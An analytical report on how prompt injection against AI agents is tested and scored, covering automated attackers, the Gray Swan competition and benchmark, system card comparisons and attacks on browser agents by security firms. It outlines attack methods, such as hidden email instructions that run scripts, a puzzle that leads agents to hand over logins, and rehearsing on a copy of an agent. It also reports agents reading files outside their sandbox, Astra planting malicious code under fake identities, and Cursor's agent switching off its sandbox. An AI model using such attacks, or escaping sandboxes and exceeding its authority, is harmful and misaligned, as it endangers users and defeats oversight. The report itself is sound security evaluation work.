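One experiment in the same paper comes close to isolating how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of instructions hidden in the content. The search program had no information about this second run and still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the real run. With full details of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time.

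Keeping the defences secret therefore stopped some of the attacks, but far from all. A developer that tests only against attackers who don't know its defences will measure a lower attack success rate, and that rate will rise if the details leak or someone works them out. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving even human testers the details of every defence in the system.

The effect of feedback is harder to isolate. In tests of four filters that scan content for injections, the attacking program received each filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. A real attacker would rarely see a confidence score. Human testers with more limited feedback also beat the filters, but the paper includes no matched run of the same program without the scores, so exactly how much the scores helped is unknown.

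The PIPETTE system, described in Help Net Security's article, illustrates the same difficulty. Its designers retrained small models to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts, while attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of cases. The twentyfold difference reflects three advantages the second group had: feedback, many more attempts, and a set of 40 cases that the researchers had chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model.

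### People against machines

Human testers were the strongest attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 people in an online competition collectively broke every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, so the result reflects the number of testers and the variety of their ideas as well as the skill of the best ones.

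A single skilled person can also find what a broad test misses. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. It also describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that later worked in up to 80% of runs. Both figures can be right, because the test covered 72 scenarios and Rehberger needed to find only one attack that worked.

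OpenAI's newer results favour the automated attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained its attacker by *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red attacks a varied group of defending models across many simulated tasks. Each task specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. A defender earns one for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to act. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

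OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models, using as much computing power as it had for some of its largest post-training runs. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding the scenarios of an earlier public competition and having GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their harmful goals. It found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

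This result conflicts less with the finding by Nasr and colleagues than it seems to. They adapted a general search program to each defence, while GPT-Red is a large model with an enormous amount of specialized practice. The two groups of human testers may also have differed in size, skill and time. OpenAI does not state in its post how many attempts each side made, so the gap between 84% and 13% might reflect the number of attempts as well as ability. Even so, the gap is large enough to make human testing alone a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

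OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 instructed to act as an attacker. Both attacked a coding agent based on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in ten new data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used less text, so its specialized training gave it skills that a capable general model lacked.

### A ten-dollar attacker

After handwritten attacks had failed against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the browser, Saban tried a low-budget automated method from the software released with *Learning to Inject*. The method adds a string of random text to a handwritten attack, runs the agent and checks whether the agent obeyed. It then changes half of the string and tries again, keeping any version that does better.

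Saban applied it to two tasks with five basic attacks each, which made ten cases per model, and allowed five queries per case. All 50 attack runs against each model failed. The whole experiment cost about $10.

Five queries is very few for a method of this kind. Nasr and colleagues note that a well-known optimization attack uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find one short string. Saban's attacker also had almost no feedback to learn from. Each string scored 1 if the agent obeyed and 0 if it didn't, and the agents never obeyed. Because every string scored 0, the attacker, which was meant to adapt, was in effect guessing at random.

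The sample is also small, and zero successes in ten cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31% for each model, even against this attacker. Saban first calls the result an "upper-budget ceiling" but later, more accurately, describes it as the floor for this family of attackers. Saban also says that a fully trained attacker might well succeed, and notes that RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model instead of guessing strings, had reached 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

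The experiment is still useful because it suggests that an attacker would probably need more than $10 and a published program to break these two agents quickly on these tasks. It also gives a rough price for practicing an attack. At ten cents a run, the 200 attempts that Shade gets in each scenario would cost about $20.

### Adaptive attackers on the desktop

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested adaptive attackers on agents that work through a graphical interface. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that spreads an attack over several steps, monitors the agent's responses and revises the attack when the agent refuses or starts to investigate. The program succeeded 66.67% of the time on the part of the RedTeamCUA benchmark that uses a copy of Reddit, compared with 37.5% for the strongest rival method. On the paper's own benchmark of 576 cases for tool-using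 agents, the rates were 32.12% and 17.71%.

A company that had tested only Conartist's strongest rival would have underestimated the risk by almost half on both benchmarks. Much of Conartist's advantage presumably comes from feedback, since the program uses the agent's reasons for refusing as guidance for the next attempt. But it also uses a different kind of deception from its rivals, and the headline comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

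*SIR* (2026) tested a self-improving attacker on 50 RedTeamCUA cases and broke the results down by harmful goal. Data theft succeeded in 20% of cases against Claude 4.6 and in 10% against both Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. File deletion and file tampering succeeded more often than data theft on every model. Service disruption succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, but that category and two others contain only two to four cases each. A larger budget evidently doesn't help equally with every goal, and a single average would hide that these agents protected private data better than they protected files.

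### Is a generous budget realistic?

Anthropic considers its Shade tests easier for the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with each attempt. On this view, the 90.93% for Opus 5 is a stress test result and doesn't predict the rate in real use.

That is a fair description of an attacker with one chosen victim. Someone who wants to rob a particular building firm can't send its owner 200 suspicious emails in a morning, and doesn't know which messages the agent will read first or what the owner will ask it to do.

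The argument is much weaker for an attacker who can rehearse. Rong and colleagues divide an attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker runs a copy of a publicly available agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, and can see what it does and why an attack fails. In the second, the attacker targets someone else's agent and gets no feedback. The victim can notice the attack only in the second phase, and by the time it begins, the attacker may already have made thousands of attempts.

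OpenAI has shown that this can work outside a benchmark, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, where it could see the simulated agent's actions. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

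The vending machine case is an imperfect model of a criminal attack, because the simulation closely matched the real system and an outsider would have to build one without OpenAI's help. For a mass-market browser agent, though, the attacker doesn't need to build a simulation, because a subscription provides the same model, harness and safeguards that the victims use. The attacker still lacks the victim's exact task and data, but CAISI's attacks carried over to tasks and environments that their designers had not used. The company that runs the agent might notice an account that keeps triggering its filters, which makes rehearsing an attack riskier but hardly rules it out.

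The coding test is in one respect harder on the attacker than real life, because Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier models, while a criminal with a subscription can practise on the current one. Shade's advantage is that it trains on the exact scenarios, which a criminal wouldn't know. The Shade result is therefore probably higher than most attackers would achieve, but it is not an upper limit. A more realistic test would let the attacker practise freely on the current product and then allow one attempt at each of many unseen scenarios. CAISI's 2025 design came close to this, and a developer could easily repeat it with a modern attacker.

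### Many victims at a low rate

The other disagreement is about the number of attempts. An attacker who can't try 200 times on one person can try once on each of a million people. The expected number of compromised agents is

number of messages × share read by a vulnerable type of agent × success rate per attempt

Suppose an attacker sends the fake supplier's enquiry to a million small firms, and 2% of them use the same type of agent to read their mail. If the attack succeeds against 0.1% of those 20,000 agents, it would compromise an average of 20 firms. At a rate of 0.01%, it would compromise an average of 2. A developer could easily miss either rate in testing before release. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test with 110 independent attempts would find no successes about 90% of the time.

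The average rate can also obscure how much an attacker gains by rehearsing. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the email, of which 990 never work and the other ten each work on 10% of the agents that read them. The average success rate is again 0.1%. An attacker who picks a version at random and sends it to the 20,000 agents has a 99% chance of compromising none and a 1% chance of compromising about 2,000. The expected number is still 20, but no single campaign would compromise about 20 agents.

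An attacker who first tries each of the 1,000 versions three times on a private copy of the agent has about a 96% chance of finding one that works. At Saban's price of ten cents a run, the 3,000 tries would cost about $300. Sending that version would then compromise about 2,000 firms, a hundred times as many as the average rate suggests.

Sending so many copies also helps the defenders, because a mail provider can recognize a message that arrives in a million inboxes and the agent's developer can update its filters. If they stopped the campaign after a tenth of the agents had read the email, it would still compromise about 200 firms.

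## Public competitions and tests commissioned by developers

Automated attackers are cheap to run but tend to repeat a few tricks. A developer can get a wider range of attacks by letting hundreds of people try to break its agent for prize money. Gray Swan, the company behind the Shade attacker, runs such competitions and made a benchmark from the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish scores on this benchmark, which is the closest thing to a comparison between the two because neither company's own tests allow one.

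### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). The final results exclude four scenarios from an opening round.

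Each scenario started in the middle of a session, after the agent had received the user's request and taken a few steps. The next thing the agent read contained the participant's text. Participants could see the whole session up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. If an attempt failed, they could edit the text and try again.

A real attacker would know much less about the session, so the researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. But more skilled attackers could exceed that bound, since OpenAI's GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did on a copy of this competition.

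The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relative gap was smaller when counted by scenario, as participants successfully attacked Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability predicted robustness poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

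These rates describe models without the filters that normally run in front of them, because the organizers asked developers to switch those off. The organizers also turned off extended reasoning for ten of the 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept it on, which makes its comparison with Opus 4.5 less direct. But reasoning probably didn't cause Gemini's poor result. When the researchers later replayed saved attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it.

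Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace until the end of the competition. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) infers that more effort always produced more successful attacks. This is true of the total count, which includes near-copies because the researchers removed only exact duplicates. One participant wrote 63 very similar attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A steady pace can therefore come from reusing one good idea as well as from finding new ones. A large crowd is still valuable because it is more likely to include someone who has that idea.

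### Harm that the user doesn't notice

Most tests count an attack as successful if the agent carries out the harmful action. This competition usually also required the agent's final message to hide what had happened. In the building firm's inbox, the attack would succeed if the agent forwarded the invoices and then returned an ordinary summary, but not if it mentioned the forwarding to the owner.

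Two judges applied this rule. A program compared the agent's actions with the harmful action specified in the scenario. A language model, which was not shown the attacker's text, scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Every score had to be above 7, a threshold that Dziemian and colleagues took from earlier competitions and did not tune on this one.

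In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if both judges agreed. The program alone decided seven scenarios, and the language model alone decided two. The blog post's statement that every successful attack had to stay hidden is therefore true only of the 34 scenarios that used the language model. Requiring both judges to agree kept a false alarm by one from counting as a success, which is useful when true successes are rare.

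The concealment rule lowers the rates considerably, although stolen invoices are a loss even if the user learns of the theft straight afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is the better one to compare with Anthropic's own browser test, which doesn't require concealment.

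Participants also had some influence on the rate. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The researchers counted the rest as failures, so the total omits any success that a participant overlooked or didn't bother to submit.

### The computer-use results

For the eight computer-use scenarios, Gray Swan built small web applications, such as a booking system and a dashboard for content moderators, and let participants write in places like sidebars and advertisements. Three of the 13 models could not process images and were not tested. Against the other ten, 3.13% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding.

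The most and least robust models were both easier to hijack when they worked through a graphical interface than when they used tools, although the average failure rate over all models was lower for computer use. Opus 4.5, the most robust, failed in 1.1% of computer-use attempts and 0.6% of tool-use attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, failed in 16.2% and 8.9%.

Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.96% to 3.31% for computer use. This interval is much too narrow for claims about computer use in general, because all the attempts come from eight scenarios. Those scenarios were also fairly artificial. The researchers based the coding scenarios on records of real sessions and suspect that this made them easier for the models, which may have seen similar material in safety training. They plan to make the other two kinds of scenario more realistic, which could change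 how the three kinds rank.

### Sponsors, institutes and authors

The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the competition. Gray Swan hosted it, built the benchmark and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design. Meta helped to develop scenarios and environments, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The paper's co-authors include staff from all three companies, the UK institute and the US centre CAISI. The UK institute and CAISI also gave feedback on the scoring and the scenarios. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis as well, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

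The company that proposed the competition also had the best results, while Google, whose model did worst, had no authors on the paper. Participants had little opportunity to favour a sponsor, because each saw the models under random names and in a random order, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Sponsors could more easily have influenced the results through the scenarios, which several of them helped to design, but there is no evidence that they did.

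The two institutes receive all the attack data, so they can rerun the full benchmark without Gray Swan. Each participating developer receives the data on attacks against its own models and against open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The public gets the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight model from Alibaba but on none of the closed models. An outside researcher can therefore test new attacks in the same scenarios but can't check a developer's published score without asking Gray Swan to run the test.

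### Turning a competition into a benchmark

Repeating a competition for every new model is slow, so Gray Swan saves successful attacks and replays them. The set used in the paper contained 2,679 attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates are about five times as high as in the competition, because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model.

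Attacks that had succeeded against a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's open model never worked on Opus 4.5. A saved attack may fail when replayed on the same model, which is one reason to replay it several times.

The benchmark in the developers' system cards uses newer scenarios and attacks from competitions in 2026. Gray Swan removes duplicates and keeps attacks that work on several of the models in the competition, which makes the test harder than a random sample of attempts. But an attack that exploits a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to be included, so the benchmark mostly measures weaknesses that models share. A model can score well on it and still have a serious weakness that no other company's model has.

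Anthropic now excludes from its comparison any model that participants attacked in the source competitions, because many of the saved attacks were tailored to those models. The original paper's data support this decision. The 44 attacks developed against Opus 4.5 made up less than 2% of the replayed set, but at least half of them worked on it again, so they accounted for about a third or more of all successes against it. The exclusion makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining scores cover only attacks developed against other models. They don't show how well a model such as Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker who practises on it directly.

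Gray Swan reports how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios. Each attempt is one run of a saved attack, so nobody revises the attack between attempts. Gray Swan's previous benchmark went up to 100 attempts. Anthropic retired it in mid-2026 because recent Claude models had come close to a perfect score and it covered only tool use.

### Why Opus 5 has two scores

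In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for the model, the lowest of any model listed. In its September card for Fable 5.1, it reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5. The table shows what changed between the two cards.

| | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Saved attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Source competitions (2026) | First quarter | First and second quarters |
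| Probes for hidden instructions | Off | Off |
| Classifiers for dangerous content | Off | On, with handovers to Opus 4.8 |
| Models attacked in the competitions | Shown with a warning | Left out |
| Opus 5, one attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Opus 5, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Extended reasoning was on in both tests. The rate for Opus 5 could have risen because the set of attacks was larger or because handovers sent some requests to the less robust Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 5 handed over requests on this benchmark. If it did so in 23% of runs, as Fable 5.1 did, the weighted average of the July rates for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 would be about 0.27% for a single attempt, well short of 0.4%.

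Comparing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 provides better evidence because they are the same model with different safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% within 15 attempts. In September, Fable 5 scored 6.5%, and 60% of its runs were handed over. But attacks succeeded slightly less often in the runs handed over (1.13%) than in those Fable 5 answered itself (1.43%), so handovers can't explain the increase. The new scenarios and attacks almost certainly account for most of the rise in both models.

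If Opus 5 still averaged 2.0% on the 28 original scenarios, it would have to average about 13.5% on the nine new ones to reach 4.8% overall. The new scenarios alone would then have raised its rate from nearly negligible to one that should worry a buyer. Both scores are correct, but a score on this benchmark means little unless the reader knows which edition it comes from.

Opus 5's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also smaller on the larger set, though still clear. In July, Anthropic wrote that an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol (20.0%) as against Opus 5. On the larger set, OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol, less than six times the September figure for Opus 5.

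### One benchmark in two companies' cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published their September scores two days apart.

| Model | Company reporting | Saved attacks | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,804 | 1.0% | Content classifiers with handovers; no injection probes |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,804 | 4.8% | Same |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% | On, but not specified |
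| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% | Not stated |

Six extra attacks can't explain the difference between 1.0% and 8.5%. Differences in safeguards are a bigger problem for the comparison. OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a saved version of the model) but doesn't list the safeguards. Anthropic switched off the protections it designed against hidden instructions and left on only those meant for other dangers. As far as Anthropic knows, other companies' models run as they do for the public, with or without extra protection. On balance, these differences probably favour OpenAI, so they are unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead.

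OpenAI's comparison of its own two models is harder to interpret because Sol may have run with fewer safeguards than Astra. If so, part of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% came from the safeguards rather than the model. OpenAI could resolve this by stating in its card which safeguards each model ran with.

Fable 5.1's score depends on only five successful attacks out of the 7,124 that Gray Swan ran, about 193 per scenario. If each success was in a different scenario, 15 runs chosen at random from one of those five scenarios would include its success about 7.8% of the time. Averaged across all 37 scenarios, that gives 1.05%, and the same calculation for ten attempts gives 0.7%. Both match the published figures. With so few successes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.4%, even if the runs were independent. That range is below the 4.8% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra.

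Anthropic also breaks its score down by type of agent. Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The 4.1% is the most relevant figure for someone choosing a desktop agent, although it comes from at most four successful runs. OpenAI gives only the overall average in its text, which could hide a similar concentration in Astra's results.

A model may also score better on the benchmark because it has trained on similar attacks. Gray Swan shares attack data with developers so that they can train their models to resist attacks, but according to Dziemian, it holds back part of the data to keep later tests meaningful. It also plans new competitions every quarter, which is probably the stronger protection because models cannot have already trained on newly written attacks.

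### Live bug bounties

A live bug bounty addresses the benchmark's main gap because people attack the new model itself. Anthropic and Gray Swan held their first in time for the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8. For one week, expert attackers competed for prizes across 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser. They did not know which model they were attacking, and each could submit at most one successful attack per model in each scenario. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 also did better than all comparable models from other companies.

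The second bounty, for Sonnet 5, had 11 new scenarios. Three involved computer use, and none was listed as browser use. Anthropic reported these shares of successful attempts:

| Model | All scenarios | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% |

Overall, attacks succeeded in roughly 0.2% of attempts against Sonnet 5, 3.08% against GPT-5.5, 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% against the worst model. As on the benchmark, the Claude models ran without the additional protections in Anthropic's products, while the others ran in their normal public configuration, so the settings probably don't explain Anthropic's lead.

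The computer-use figures need more caution because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. A rate of 0.07% is about one success per 1,400 attempts, so the tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 could come from a single success against each.

The tie also doesn't extend to browsers. In Anthropic's own browser test without safeguards, nearly a third of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and fewer than 1% against Sonnet 5. The attacks were first developed against Opus 4.7, so they may have suited Opus 4.8 because it is the most closely related model. Or Opus 4.8 may have had a real weakness in browsers that the second bounty could not have revealed, because it had no browser scenarios. Repeating the May bounty's four browser scenarios with both models would have helped to settle the question.

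Bounties have not kept up with model releases. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not included in the second bounty because Anthropic had withdrawn them under a US government export control directive. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic was still setting up that model's bounty and promised to add the results later. The September card for Fable 5.1 contains no bounty results for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Its evidence on hidden instructions comes from saved attacks and from Shade, so it includes no new attacks by a crowd of people on what was then Anthropic's newest model.

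### Other outside tests before release

Outside testers also look for harms unrelated to hidden instructions. In early 2026, VentureBeat listed Gray Swan, the UK institute and the research group Apollo as Anthropic's outside testers. It reported that OpenAI had more than 400 external testers and that Google had the UK institute, Apollo and two security firms. Readers can't tell from such a list what the testers were allowed to do or what they found, and the published findings vary a good deal in detail.

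While testing Fable 5.1 before release, one of Anthropic's partners caught the agent reading files outside its sandbox. The partner then found that Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that its own tests had missed. This is strong evidence for outside testing, because a company can't easily measure what its own tests miss.

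The partner's discovery is public because Anthropic included it in the card. Anthropic has not described two further observations by outside partners because it needs a third party's approval to do so. It considers both less concerning than the sandbox incident, but readers cannot verify this. Readers know about the omission only because a Claude model identified it when Anthropic asked it to review the draft card against internal records.

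The UK institute tested Opus 5 on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which an agent tries to carry out an attack. Anthropic published the results in its own card as part of the evidence that the model was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. Tests like this measure how much damage an agent could do if someone misused or hijacked it, not how easy it is to hijack.

Published findings can also reach few people. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra with the system card. The announcement highlighted that Sol had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never had. It omitted independent tests, described in the system card, in which Astra created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Someone who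 read only the announcement would have had far too favourable an impression of Astra's behaviour.

Some testers publish under their own names, so readers can compare their accounts with the developer's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones in a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Sol had solved 14% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. Like the UK institute's cyber ranges, this test measures capability, not resistance to hidden instructions.

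CAISI has also published its own comparison of how easily attackers can hijack different companies' agents. It found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier than leading American ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over users' login details. Because DeepSeek releases its models' weights, an outside body can run such a test on its own computers, choose the settings, and publish the result without the developer's permission.

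## Attacks by outside researchers on released browser agents

Competitions and commissioned tests mostly measure a model in an environment built for testing. Security researchers also attack the finished products that customers install, without a commission from the developer and often with only a subscription. Between late 2025 and October 2026, they found ways to hijack browser agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, while Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting attack success rates close to zero. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the attacks predate the newest models and safeguards, and several exploited parts of the product that the developers' tests leave out.

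### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have enforced the *same-origin policy*, a rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content, even when one is embedded in the other. If the building firm's webmail page carries an advertisement from another site, the advertisement can't read the emails around it. But an agent that summarises the page may read both, and the advertisement could contain hidden instructions to type the emails into a form in the advertisement.

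Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined how seven products handle this rule. The two University of Washington researchers tested the latest stable version of each product in late January and early February 2026. They embedded a page from one domain in a page from another and gave each page different facts about an invented person called Alice. If an agent viewing the outer page mentioned a fact that appeared only in the embedded page, it had read across the boundary between the two domains.

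ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read embedded pages. All four could also type into pages, so an attacker who hijacked one could use it to carry data from one site to another. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode didn't read embedded pages, although Copilot read other open tabs without asking permission.

The researchers built a working data-theft attack only for Atlas. Using a simplified injection, they stole content from an embedded page through the outer page, then stole content from the outer page through the embedded one. Claude, Gemini and Comet declined to follow basic instructions on a page, and the researchers didn't try more sophisticated ones because they were studying browser design.

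Those refusals are weak evidence of robustness. Roesner and Kohlbrenner repeated each failed request at least three times, but an agent that obeyed half the time would still refuse three times in a row one time in eight. The findings about access are much firmer, because a single success shows that an agent can read an embedded page.

Claude for Chrome had the most power of the seven agents. It could run scripts on any page and, like Atlas, read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. The researchers had set Claude to act without asking. When they used an embedded page to instruct it to alter the surrounding page, it still did so only after the user confirmed.

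An ordinary browser enforces the barrier between sites in code, through the same-origin policy, but in these four products the barrier is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Even a 1% attack success rate, which is impressive for a language model, would be an unacceptable failure rate for the same-origin policy.

One of the study's attacks uses false information instead of hidden instructions. A page gives, for example, a wrong telephone number for the user's bank, and the agent stores it in its chat history and repeats it weeks later as fact. The researchers saw Atlas, Gemini and Comet mix information from different sites in this way. A test that checks only whether an agent obeys instructions from a page would miss this attack.

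### Zenity's demonstrations at Black Hat

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented its research at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a total of more than 20 security issues in five companies' products. The table combines Zenity's own reports with SC Media's account of the talk.

| Product | What the researchers made the agent do | Developer's response |
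|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Send phishing messages to a user's WhatsApp contacts; order goods to the attacker's address | Acknowledged the risk; says it deployed an update |
| Claude in Chrome | Copy a Gmail inbox; share Google Drive files; help to take over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Closed one report as informative and the other as a duplicate |
| Perplexity Comet | Take over a password manager and the whole computer | Fixed the flaw that gave access to local files |
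| Edge with Copilot | Visit a site that ran malware in the background | Not reported separately |
| Chrome with Gemini | Delete servers in a user's Amazon cloud account | Patched every reported flaw and paid a $1,000 bounty |

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser its researchers had tested. In their main attack, the user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a social media post. A planted comment sends the agent to the attacker's site, which presents the harmful steps as part of signing up.

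Most of the defences the researchers encountered relied on judging whether a page looked suspicious or whether the user really wanted an action. The researchers got past each of these by changing how they presented the attack. One filter was tuned for English and caught much less in another language. The only defence that held was a fixed rule in the code that stopped Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did.

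Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that starts when the user asks for a summary of recent emails. Claude provides the summary, but hidden instructions in one email also lead it to run the attacker's script. The script runs inside the user's logged-in session, so it can read the inbox and collect the codes that other services send to confirm a login.

According to the researchers, this worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, because the script tool didn't need the approval that other actions did. In the Google Drive attack, the user first had to approve a harmless-looking plan that included Drive, although news coverage described the attacks as needing no click from the user.

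### LayerX's six products

In June 2026, LayerX, another security company, published a demonstration of an attack on Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns that normal rules don't apply in the game. The last step tells the agent to copy text from another page, which is the user's private code repository, and hand over the login details stored there.

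All six agents did so. The researchers had planted the login details in a plain text file, and the user had asked the agent to play, which makes the attack less stealthy than a hidden line in an email. LayerX gives no success rate or version numbers.

The findings were also months old by the time the public saw them. LayerX had reported them to five of the developers in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. LayerX lists OpenAI's flaw as fixed, its report to Perplexity as closed or ignored, and Anthropic's patch as failed. The three smaller companies never answered. A June headline about six vulnerable browsers therefore included at least one that was no longer vulnerable to that attack.

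### Flaws outside the model

Some attacks don't depend on fooling the model. BeyondMachines describes a conventional web security flaw that gave attackers control of Claude's extension in versions before 1.0.41, which Anthropic released on 15 January 2026. In another group of attacks, a malicious browser extension on the user's computer sends Claude commands as if it were the user. The commands arrive where the user's own requests would, so the model has no third-party text to distrust.

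LatestLY's *Anthropic Claude in Chrome Extension Vulnerable to Hijacking* reports that Anthropic released version 1.0.70 to fix a flaw of this kind found by LayerX. The security company Manifold later found that a similar bypass still worked. According to TechRadar, Manifold reproduced the bypass with Opus, Sonnet and Fable models selected, and the relevant code hadn't changed in eight releases. Getting the same result with different models is good evidence that the fault is in the extension, which training a more robust model wouldn't fix.

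Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes how the company Forever Security attacked the browsers built into five coding assistants, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. A normal browser has three protections: it stops pages from running commands on the computer, local files from reading other files, and pages from writing their own address in the address bar. Each developer had loosened the rules so that the AI could preview a project, and one of these protections failed in each product. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, opening a single file from a malicious project exposed the rest of the disk.

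The attack on Cursor combined a permission flaw with the model's own behaviour. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the attacker's command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, and the attack succeeded. Nothing on the page had told the agent to do this. OpenAI measures this tendency by starting an agent at a barrier. Forever Security says the attack doesn't work every time.

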